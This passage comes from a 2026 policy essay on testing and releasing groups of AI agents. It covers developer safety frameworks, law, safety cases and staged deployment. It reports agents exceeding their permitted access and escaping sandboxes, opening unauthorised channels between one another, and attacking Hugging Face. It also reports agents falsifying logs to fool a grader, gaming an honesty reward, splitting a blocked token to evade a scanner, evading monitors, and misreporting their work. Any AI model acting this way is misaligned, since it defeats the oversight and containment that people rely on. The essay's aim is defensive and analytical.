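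Working alone, Opus 5 averaged $11,182 over five runs and led the ranking. In an Arena round on 24 July, it came second with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400 and ahead of Kimi K3 with about $3,200. The agents knew their rivals were AI models but not which ones, because all of them used human pseudonyms. The $400 gap does not show that Sol is the better competitor, because the three results come from the same round and count as a single observation.

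The agents' conduct is more informative than their bank balances. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 invented bids from suppliers, broke truces and ignored requests for refunds. Of these behaviours, only breaking truces requires rivals. Yet Opus 5 had the best overall result of any Claude model so far on Anthropic's automated audit of behaviour. A model can behave well in an audit and badly when only its bank balance counts. TechRepublic stresses that the simulation does not prove Opus 5 would act this way in a live business.

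Later system cards reflect the summer's incidents in their overall risk ratings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, kept the rating at "low". These ratings cover a model in general, so a customer cannot use them to judge whether ten copies of it will work safely together.

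The card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, deals with a shared environment more directly. According to Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, it has a section on the model's tendency to publish harmful content to public package registries, from which programmers and their agents download code. This is useful to measure because agents communicated through a package service in July. A full group test would also examine what other agents do when they find the content.

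### How group tests go wrong

A simulation may leave out the conditions that would cause a failure in real use. Reid and colleagues list common simplifications, such as giving agents fewer tools than they will have after release, using games in place of real work and ending runs before agents have adapted to one another. Adding detail does not always help, because a simulated company can look realistic and still differ from the company that will use the product. Developers can reduce this problem by building the simulation from records of real work and checking that it reproduces failures they have already seen.

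Identical copies of an agent tend to make the same choices, so a test that starts them all together with the same instructions and no history may exaggerate correlated failure. It may also miss misunderstandings between agents that differ more. The developer should give most of its test agents different starting times, tasks and histories, and keep some runs with identical copies as a worst case.

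Models may also recognise that they are in a test. According to Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 said it was being tested more often than other recent models did. Petri, an automated auditing tool, gave the opposite result, but Anthropic seemed confident that the tool was wrong. Test recognition is hard to measure in one agent and harder in a group, where one suspicious agent can alert the rest. Testers can search the logs for remarks about being tested and compare runs with and without them, although an agent may recognise a test without mentioning it.

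Agents can also find the answers to a published test. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, it found 11 cases in which a team of agents had solved a problem in an unintended way. After Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the team still got eight of them right, and its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Such checks matter more in a safety test, where a single undetected shortcut could turn a failure into a pass.

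Testing a group of agents can cause damage. Anderson notes that the attack on Hugging Face came out of an evaluation for which OpenAI had deliberately disabled monitoring systems. In the British tests, agents coordinated across runs and used GitHub accounts that other agents had created. A developer that puts many capable agents together, gives them impossible tasks and lets them run for days recreates much of what went wrong in July.

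Such a test should therefore start with a few agents, no internet access, and imitations of the outside services the product relies on. The developer should give each run its own credentials and erase everything the agents could write to before the next run. Monitoring should run throughout the test, and the agents should have no access to it. A named person should have the authority and the duty to stop the test if agents open an unauthorised channel. These precautions make the test less realistic, because agents may notice that a service is fake and developers cannot observe what the agents would do on the open internet. For tasks such as hacking, the loss of realism is worth accepting because the people whose systems the agents might reach have not agreed to take part.

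## What developers' safety frameworks and the law require

A developer that finds a serious fault in a test of a group of agents has to work out what its own safety framework and the law require. This is often unclear, because companies and legislators wrote most of these rules about "the model", and it isn't obvious that the term covers fifty copies of a model working together.

### What the frameworks assess

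METR proposed the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its own that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve such frameworks.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any release that could plausibly reach a capability threshold and raise risks that OpenAI has not already addressed. Its examples include every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, "any agentic system" that substantially advances what AI can do, and significant new features for an existing model. So an agent product can need its own assessment, and adding subagents to a product already on sale may require another.

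OpenAI's framework tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. At High, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before release, and at Critical it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The thresholds are meant for catastrophes, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Agents that fix prices or sabotage one another's work in a customer's repository do far less harm than that, so the framework gives OpenAI no reason to hold back a product with those faults.

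OpenAI defines most of its thresholds in terms of a single model. In cybersecurity, a model is rated High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The testing rules are broader. Testers should use "the best presently-available scaffolds", meaning the software that runs the model, much like a harness. That arguably includes an orchestrator with fifty subagents.

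In the framework's lists of risks, the closest reference to interaction between agents is a model "colluding with oversight models". This falls under a research category, which means OpenAI studies the ability but has no thresholds for it. To track group behaviour as a separate danger, OpenAI would have to find the risk plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The July attack is good evidence that the risk is plausible. Measurability is harder to establish because no standard test of group behaviour exists.

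OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) to revise the framework to reflect future models and the environments they operate in. It does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

OpenAI designed its second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It sets a much lower bar for harm and covers harms such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. If the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI does not deploy the model without further safeguards.

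None of the risk tiers in OpenAI's framework refers to agents acting together. The closest category is loss of control, which OpenAI defines as being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This includes a model evading its developer's controls, so the July agents would probably fit, because they evaded OpenAI's. But being able to shut down one agent does not mean a developer controls the group, because other agents can carry on its work.

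When OpenAI accepts a risk, this framework requires it to record why, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". This rule could be useful for groups of agents. For an agent product, the conditions could include more copies of the agent or a new service that all the copies can write to.

Anthropic's approach relies less on thresholds. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company calls a voluntary framework, combines recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of planned safety work, and Risk Reports that outsiders review. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and that its chief executive, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust are among those who can veto big advances in capability. He describes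 the policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". A Risk Report covers the overall risk from Anthropic's models, so it can discuss groups of agents, but that is different from a rule that lets a group test stop a release.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is closer to OpenAI's. It sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards.

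### A threshold that only a group crosses

Suppose a developer tests a new model on 20 simulated, well-defended company networks. The developer decided in advance that breaking into 10 of them without human help would indicate that the model had crossed the High threshold for cybersecurity. A single agent breaks into 4, but 50 copies that share notes break into 14. The developer wants to sell the model in a coding product that can run 50 subagents.

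OpenAI's Preparedness Framework clearly covers this release, but it does not settle whether the model's score is four or 14. On a literal reading the score is four, because a group of fifty agents is not a model. The purpose of the tests supports 14, because OpenAI runs them to estimate how much an attacker could do with the model, and an attacker can run fifty copies as easily as a customer can.

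If OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, accepts the score of 14, it will rate the model High. OpenAI then has to hold the release until it is confident that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The delay might be short, because OpenAI expects most releases to reuse existing safeguards. The committee could also recommend a different form of release, such as one limited to five subagents. That limit would achieve little if customers could buy direct access to the model and set up the other 45 themselves.

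OpenAI has sometimes applied a stricter standard than requiring evidence that a model has crossed a threshold. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of ability in its Astra model. By the same standard, a developer with good reason to suspect that fifty copies of a model would together cross a threshold should treat the threshold as crossed until it has tested them.

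But the framework does not explicitly require a test with fifty agents. If the testers run one agent at a time, they record four networks out of 20, the committee sees a model below the threshold, and the release goes ahead.

One of OpenAI's thresholds avoids this problem because it describes a result, regardless of whether one agent or 10,000 achieved it. A model is Critical for AI self-improvement if, among other possibilities, it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months.

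At Anthropic, a score of 14 networks out of 20 would be evidence for the next Risk Report and for the people who can veto a big advance. They could hold the release, but on Zvi's reading the policy would not require them to. Anthropic's earlier policy would have been stricter if the company had counted the group's score. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports that the 2023 version committed Anthropic to halting development and deployment if a model could cross certain risk thresholds. Since February 2026, the company no longer promises to stop developing a potentially dangerous model if a competitor has released a similar one.

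OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if another company releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. To compare the fifty-agent product fairly, OpenAI would also have to test fifty copies of the competitor's model as a group.

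Even after a threshold is crossed, "sufficiently minimize" leaves much to judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from 2025, objects that OpenAI specifies no sufficient level of assurance, so the phrase could describe the standard for any dangerous ability. It also argues that behavioural tests are weak evidence about a model that misbehaves only rarely. The wording is vague enough that OpenAI's leaders could either require developers to test groups of agents before release or release a product without such a test.

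### Safety cases

A safety case would make it harder to leave out the group test. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to safety-critical industries, where a safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular context. A threshold lets a developer release a model unless a test shows danger, whereas a safety case requires the developer to argue that the model is safe, and a missing step in that argument is a reason to wait.

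OpenAI set out guidelines for safer training at the end of September 2026. It called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for its results. They do not cover the use of a model inside the company or its release to customers.

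OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) goes further. OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. In the research stage, teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, break out of their environments or "communicate with agents they are meant to be isolated from". Testing whether OpenAI can keep agents apart is a sensible response to the message boards, but a product whose agents are supposed to work together needs evidence that their permitted communication stays harmless.

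Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has much of the structure of a safety case. Its section on misaligned models argues for eight claims. One is that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and that Anthropic has not noticed. Another is that misalignment that appears only in certain contexts can be expected to cause little harm. The report also argues that this second kind of misalignment is less likely to cause a catastrophe when customers use a model than when Anthropic does.

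Anderson considers the report thoughtful and its assessment of present risk broadly reasonable, but he thinks it underestimates the risk of very widespread correlated failures in the places where they would do most harm. He also expects many of its arguments to stop working as models become more capable, especially if companies train them more in groups. He thinks a safety case would fail if it relied on evidence that current models do not pursue one hidden goal across all contexts. Many agents can go wrong together without such a goal, because they read the same file or copy one another. Anthropic partly accepts this criticism in its own list of limitations, where it acknowledges that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

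An example shows why the correlation matters. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of misbehaving on any given day. On average, one copy misbehaves per day. If the copies fail independently, the chance that ten or more misbehave on the same day is about one in ten million. If a shared web page sets them all off together, the average is the same, but all 1,000 misbehave at once about once every three years and none misbehave on other days. A security team that can handle one misbehaving agent a day may be unable to handle 1,000, so a safety case based on the average would miss the main danger.

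The Preparedness Framework lists five kinds of claim that OpenAI could use to argue that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm. Each becomes harder to support for a group:

- The model cannot carry out the harmful task by itself. A group may still manage it, as in the case of the 20 networks.
- The model has good values. Shen and colleagues found that older Claude agents behaved less ethically in teams than alone.
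- The model follows its instructions. The developer also has to show that it keeps following them when another agent tells it to do something else.
- Monitoring would catch the harm. Anderson cites work by Makins and colleagues which found that monitoring agents one at a time fails when someone splits a harmful task among them.
- The model lacks the access or the staying power to do harm. In July, agents' notes outlasted them on the message board.

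A safety case for the fifty-agent coding product would therefore have to specify how many agents may run together, what each can read and write, and which other agents they will interact with. It would need results from runs of the whole group with the product's safeguards on, and could claim no more than those results support. It would have to show that whatever misleads the agents would not also mislead the monitor. If the developer later raised the limit to 500 agents, the safety case would no longer hold without new evidence.

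### What the law requires

The European Union, California and New York all have laws on the most advanced AI models. These laws mainly require developers to assess risks, publish or submit an account of what they have done, and report serious incidents. None of them requires a regulator's approval before release.

| Law | Before release | Reporting an incident | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, and send the EU's AI Office a report | Within 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
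| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) | Publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report on it | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework | Within 72 hours | From January 2027 |

The Code of Practice is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way to comply with the AI Act. It refers to group behaviour more clearly than the other rules do, listing collusion, miscoordination and conflict with other AI systems among the tendencies that can make a model a source of systemic risk. A developer that has signed the Code has to consider these tendencies when it identifies risks. The Code doesn't require any particular group test, so a developer could judge collusion unlikely and take no further action, although it would have to defend that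 judgement to the AI Office.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the website TensorFeed. It defines catastrophic risk by what a frontier model might do, such as carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evade its developer's control. It has no separate category for agents that cause harm together. A court or regulator could still treat an attack by many copies of one model as that model's conduct. It is less clear how the law would apply if the agents came from three companies and no single company's agents could have done the damage alone.

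The July attack shows how the reporting rules could miss a group failure. Under California's law, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack on Hugging Face caused neither. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls also counts, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and indicates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Some of the July agents falsified their logs during a hacking test, but METR found that they were trying to fool an automatic grader. OpenAI could have argued either way about whether it had to report this.

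The first message board would have been even easier to leave out, because it had harmed nobody when staff traced it in June. Yet it was the most useful warning OpenAI received before the attack.

These laws place their main duties on the companies that train the most advanced models. Many firms build agent products on another company's model, and they mostly fall outside these laws. They can decide how many agents run together without having to report it under these laws, and the companies that must report may not know what their customers have built.

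### Proposed changes and what they would cost

Both OpenAI and Anthropic now ask for stricter laws. OpenAI's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) calls for mandatory national rules based on capability. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a more detailed outline with five rules.

Amodei's first rule would require companies to assess risks before they train a model or use it internally, as well as before they release it. The rule would have covered the July test. Anthropic already assesses some of these risks, so it would have a modest amount of extra work. A company that now assesses only finished products would have to start much earlier.

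The second rule would have government agencies or licensed third parties test models. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that the government could block a model it judged unsafe. A developer would have to wait for the tests and might not be able to release its model. Whether the tests covered groups of agents would depend largely on the testers' instructions. If they tested one agent at a time, the developer would learn nothing about how its agents behave together.

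Amodei also wants independent evaluators inside companies, with access similar to an employee's. Developers would have to find staff time for them and trust them with secrets. In June, such an evaluator might have told OpenAI's leaders about the message board.

Under the fourth rule, companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The rule would slow the development of the next model and give the company time to see how copies of the more capable one behave together. It would not directly delay the sale of an agent product.

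The last rule would let the government block training or deployment if a model's abilities passed certain limits without matching progress in safety. Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and is moving more than 100 additional technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring. In The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Each company would lose less ground to competitors under a legal limit that applied to all of them than by delaying on its own.

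Amodei would also keep companies liable under ordinary civil law even if they met all the new requirements. This matters for faults far less serious than a catastrophe, because a developer whose agents wrecked a customer's files could not defend itself by showing that its model was under every threshold.

A few hours after Amodei's outline appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies should have to show adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set level of ability. OpenAI would base these levels on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, and on other evaluations. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. It also wouldn't capture gains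 from cooperation, because a model has the same perplexity whether a customer runs one copy or a thousand, so the other evaluations would have to measure those gains.

As InfoCom describes them, Amodei's five rules concern models rather than the number of copies that run together. Developers could close much of this gap with small changes to their own frameworks. The simplest would be to test the largest group of agents that a customer could afford to run against each capability threshold, as well as a single agent. Developers could often afford these tests. They would face a larger cost if a group crossed a threshold that a single agent did not, because they would then have to pay for safeguards or lose sales while they built them.

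A developer could also require a new review when it greatly increases the permitted number of agents. OpenAI's rule on significant new features could already cover this, but an explicit threshold would be harder to overlook. The threshold should be high enough that the product team doesn't need a review for every routine increase.

Reporting rules could cover unauthorised communication between agents before it causes damage. Requiring developers to report every improvised message board could flood regulators with minor cases. A narrower rule might require a report only when agents on separate tasks use such a channel to gain unauthorised access. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to report the message board in June, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

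## Releasing an agent product in stages

Staged deployment can catch faults that tests before release miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's existing evaluations had not captured and that appeared only after staff began using a new model. If a product's agents interact with other agents, developers should gradually increase the number of agents that can run together as well as the number of users, and require a new review before each increase in agents.

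### What to widen and what each limit costs

A developer can set at least six limits separately.

| Limit | Group failure it reduces | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | Correlated failure, because a shared fault reaches fewer organisations at once | Most customers wait, and the earliest ones run into the faults |
| Agents per task | Miscoordination, lost information, and harm that one agent could not do alone | Work that splits into parallel parts takes longer |
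| Length of run | Escalation, because agents have less time to find one another and build on each other's methods | Long jobs stop before they are complete |
| Shared memory | Harmful goals and bad habits passing to later agents | Agents forget a project's conventions and repeat old work |
| Contact with other agents | Collusion, and obedience to strangers' instructions | The user has to carry messages between agents |
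| Access to live systems | Damage outside the product from any of these failures | A person has to apply the agents' changes |

These limits depend on one another. The July attack on Hugging Face began more than two days after agents set up their main message board, so a one-day limit on runs would have stopped the earliest agents before the attack. But their notes would have stayed on the board, and later agents could have continued from them. A limit on run length works best when agents can't leave anything behind for later agents. Similarly, a ban on messages doesn't stop an agent from leaving a note in a shared file.

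There is direct evidence that longer runs bring new behaviour. In one test, OpenAI's long-running model was told to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on called for posting them to GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox (the isolated environment it ran in), found one and posted to GitHub. Earlier models had given up. A half-hour limit might have prevented the post, but it would also have hidden the behaviour from the testers. Developers should therefore test agents on longer runs than their products allow.

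Limiting what an agent can do by itself reduces its usefulness more in some products than in others. Programmers usually review changes before adding them to a shared program, so a coding agent that cannot add changes by itself is still useful. A customer-service agent is much less useful if a person must approve every reply.

### A worked ladder for a coding agent

The table gives four possible stages for releasing a coding agent that can start subagents and write to shared repositories. The numbers are illustrative, and a run means one complete job by one team of agents.

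| Stage | Users and limits | Evidence for moving up | Condition for moving back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 staff and volunteers; 3 subagents; one-hour runs; no memory between runs; private copies of repositories | 3,000 runs without an unauthorised channel; clean group tests at stage 2 limits | An agent uses another agent's credentials: return to laboratory tests |
| 2 | 2,000 users at chosen firms; 10 subagents; eight-hour runs; memory within a project; a person approves every change to a real repository | 30,000 runs without an unauthorised channel; clean group tests at stage 3 limits, with other developers' agents present | Agents on separate tasks share methods or data through an unapproved channel: return to stage 1 |
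| 3 | 20,000 users; 25 subagents; one-day runs; contact with an approved list of outside agents; automatic approval of low-risk changes | 300,000 runs without an unauthorised channel; clean group tests at stage 4 limits; a successful drill in stopping every agent | An agent follows an outside agent against its user's instructions, or one fault hits several customers in a day: return to stage 2 |
| 4 | General sale; 50 subagents; runs of several days; access to live systems, with approval for anything irreversible | A new decision for each new model or higher limit | Any earlier condition, or a failure of the controls that stop agents: return to stage 3 |

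If each user starts one run per working day, each of the first three stages takes three weeks. If no run has produced an unauthorised channel by the end of stage 1, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that the rate of such channels is below about 0.1%. If later runs are also clean, this limit falls to 0.01% after stage 2 and 0.001% after stage 3.

These bounds hold only if the developer would notice a channel. If its monitoring catches only half of them, the bounds double. Missed channels are a practical concern because OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers ask it to commit certain acts of sabotage. The runs must also be independent, so the developer should count 50 teams working in the same repository as one group.

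A clean record applies only to the limits in force at the time. Three thousand runs with three subagents are weak evidence about teams of ten, so the ladder also includes group tests at the next stage's limits. The developer can learn more by raising the limits one at a time within a stage, because if it raises several at once and the agents start to misbehave, it will not know which change was responsible.

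A single event moves the product back a stage, while moving it up takes thousands of clean runs. This imbalance is deliberate, because an event that is rare in testing can be frequent after release. Suppose a channel opens once in stage 1's 3,000 runs. If that is the true rate, 200,000 users each running the product once a day after general release would produce about 67 channels a day. But the trigger should be specific. If any stray message between agents sent the product back a stage, the developer would soon come under pressure to ignore the rule.

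To move back a stage, the developer has to change the settings and also clean up what the agents left behind. Agents may have left notes in shared memory, copied credentials or changed a service that others use. Leftovers of this kind let agents at OpenAI regain control of the package service on 19 July. The developer should show that it can find and remove them during stage 1, when there are few.

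### Why a small stage can miss a group effect

Suppose agents open an unplanned channel between themselves in one run in 10,000. A stage of 100 runs has a 1% chance of revealing this, and a stage of 10,000 runs has a 63% chance. For the stages described above, the chance is about 26% in stage 1 and 95% in stage 2.

This calculation assumes that the rate stays the same as the population grows, but many group effects become more likely because each agent has more others to meet. A population of n agents contains n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 100 agents form 4,950 pairs and 10,000 agents form about 50 million. If each pair had a one-in-a-million chance per day of a harmful exchange, 100 agents would have one about every 200 days, while 10,000 agents would have about 50 a day.

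Most agents will never meet most others, so there is less contact than the number of pairs suggests. But some effects need several agents to do the same unusual thing, and these can appear quite suddenly as the number of agents grows. For example, a note that one agent leaves in an obscure service has no effect on other agents until one of them finds it. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of looking there. The chance that at least two look is 0.4% among ten agents and over 99.9% among 1,000. A developer could repeat a ten-agent trial many times and conclude that the service was harmless.

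Early users also differ from later ones. Staff and volunteers know what the product is supposed to do and are less likely to connect it to a supplier's badly configured agent. A small release stage may include no rival agents, or none that anyone has set up to cheat.

### Simulated scale, caps and separation

One remedy is to simulate the larger population of agents before it exists. OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from internal use of Codex, its coding product. OpenAI reported that Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour. If a fault occurs independently in one task in 10,000, a set that large has a more than 99% chance of including it. But if each task runs in its own sealed environment, even a million tasks will not reveal a fault that requires two agents to interact. To reveal such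 faults, the simulated agents need to share the files and services that real ones would share.

Repeated runs with large groups of agents get expensive. In Anthropic's search for software vulnerabilities, each agent used about 600,000 tokens. At $40 per million tokens, the price used earlier, a run with 10,000 agents would cost about $240,000, and 60 runs would cost over $14 million. A developer might afford only one or two. It could save money by surrounding a few hundred real agents with scripts that leave messages and edit files. This would show how the agents respond to a crowd, but not what happens when members of the crowd copy one another.

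Capping the number of agents that run at once limits the damage even from effects that nobody has predicted. To work, the cap has to cover all the agents that share a resource, such as a repository. If 200 customers use the same repository, a cap of 50 agents per customer still allows 10,000 agents there. The developer could instead cap how many of its agents write to one repository at a time and make the rest wait, though this would slow its customers at busy times. The developer still couldn't count other companies' agents.

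Separating customers' agents reduces the number of pairs that can interact without reducing the number of agents. Ten thousand agents in 1,000 separate groups of ten have 45,000 possible pairs, compared with about 50 million in one population. With the same one-in-a-million daily chance per pair, a harmful exchange would occur about once every 22 days instead of 50 times a day. Each customer's agents would need their own storage, credentials and copies of common services, which costs more to run. Agents would also no longer benefit from fixes that other customers' agents discover.

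Separation can also fail. After the July attack, OpenAI removed shared services that might be vulnerable and redesigned its network controls so that, it wrote, one break-in would not by itself give an agent access to the internet or to other internal networks. In September, the company set teams of agents to attack its defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's finding that the agents escaped their sandboxes and "found ways to communicate across isolation boundaries". They used previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. A developer that relies on separation should therefore have groups of agents try to defeat it. Even if the separation holds, customers' agents will still encounter each other in public repositories to which those customers contribute.

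### OpenAI's pauses and releases in 2026

OpenAI stopped, restricted and restored several models in 2026. Evidence about groups affected some of these decisions much more than others.

The long-running model that posted to GitHub is the clearest example of a stage that worked. OpenAI had given it to only a limited number of staff and was monitoring their use. In another case, a scanner detected an authentication token (a kind of password) and blocked the model, which then split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them when it needed the token. OpenAI withdrew the model, built new tests from the failures, trained it to remember instructions for longer and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of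 low severity. One of the missed actions was an attempt to kill every process the model could reach, which failed only because the command timed out.

OpenAI restored limited access some weeks before it published this account on 20 July. The reasons it gives concern one model's conduct, not groups of agents. But the agent's GitHub post did have a group effect, which withdrawing the model could not undo. OpenAI closed the post quickly, yet other participants had already seen the method, and at least six later record entries cited it. When another company, Prime Intellect, tested Claude Opus 4.7 on the same benchmark, the Claude agent found the post, used the method and credited it.

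The careful access in this stage also applied to only one group of staff. It had no effect on tests elsewhere in the company, including the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI's August pauses had mixed causes. On 7 August, because of Astra's hacking ability, OpenAI stopped any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls. It noted that Astra had played no part in the July attack. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release, and said its largest planned training run was still on hold. It cited both the Hugging Face incident and Astra's ability, and outsiders cannot tell whether either alone would have been enough. The incident's influence is clearer in the changes OpenAI made. It removed shared services and isolated tasks from one another, which directly addresses how the agents met. The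 large run restarted on 28 August.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that in September OpenAI halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after a single agent got through a gap in the company's network restrictions during a training run. Teams of agents later attacked the repaired defences, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found before training resumed on 1 October. These group tests helped OpenAI decide when to end the pause.

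Outsiders have only partly checked the repairs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier that year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this as of 22 October.

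OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September with different permissions for different users. Only a handful of partners would get its most advanced cybersecurity abilities at first, according to Fortune (2026). Other defenders were to follow through the Daybreak Blue programme. OpenAI staged access this way because of what one model could do. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the model found and used two previously unknown flaws during a test.

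The July attack influenced Astra's safety tests as well. OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added tempting targets in the surrounding systems, to see whether a model would attack those instead of solving its task. Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is good evidence that Astra is less likely to start an attack when it gets stuck. But OpenAI does not describe any messages from peers in the test, though such messages pressured some hesitant agents to continue in July. The seven main findings in the *Safety overview* are also about the model and its safeguards, not how several copies behave together.

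Later that month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done. It had become better at finishing difficult tasks but sometimes turned to outside tools without asking. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that OpenAI will look for the cause and keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6.

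These reasons are about one agent and its user, but both faults would probably be worse in a team. An orchestrator has to rely on its subagents' reports of their work, and one false report can mislead every agent that builds on it. An agent that tries to use outside services without permission is also more likely to find a place where other agents have left messages. OpenAI rejected this model without needing a group test, which shows that testing one agent can sometimes remove a group risk before anyone has measured it.

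### Anthropic's paused tests and training

Anthropic also paused some of its work that summer. On 31 August, it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped internal ones, and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Both kinds of test and most of the training had resumed by then, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for human review or an updated classifier. Twelve days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had contrasted OpenAI's pause with Anthropic's insistence that it did not need to slow down because its own safety measures were solid enough.

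Evidence about groups of agents played little direct part in these pauses. Anthropic had found that Claude models broke into real systems during tests that a partner had accidentally left connected to the internet. A later assessment by Anthropic covers four such incidents across seven runs. Each run involved a single copy of Claude working for roughly 10 to 34 hours, and the company found no attempt to coordinate with other agents. The British tests, in which Mythos 5 agents did coordinate across runs, also contributed to the pauses. But Anthropic's August post treats that case as unauthorised action by one model, and the later assessment leaves it for separate study.

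OpenAI's disclosure of the July attack prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Some of Anthropic's new rules for testers would also help with groups of agents. One rule is to confirm that each task has a solution, since agents with impossible tasks look for other routes. Another is to have a model try to escape from the sandbox before the real test starts. Testers could extend the second rule by using several agents and checking whether they can reach one another.

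Anthropic had already shown how a developer can return to an earlier stage during training. In February, it noticed Mythos Preview writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and gaming a reward for honesty. It discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier version of the model. In April, it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. These steps, like the later delay to training its next model, limit what one model learns but don't change how many copies a customer may run together.

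### OpenClaw agents on Moltbook

In early 2026, a large group of agents formed without a staged release. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and can connect to their email, files and messaging apps. In late January, a website called Moltbook opened as a forum where any owner could send their agent to post and reply to other agents while people watched.

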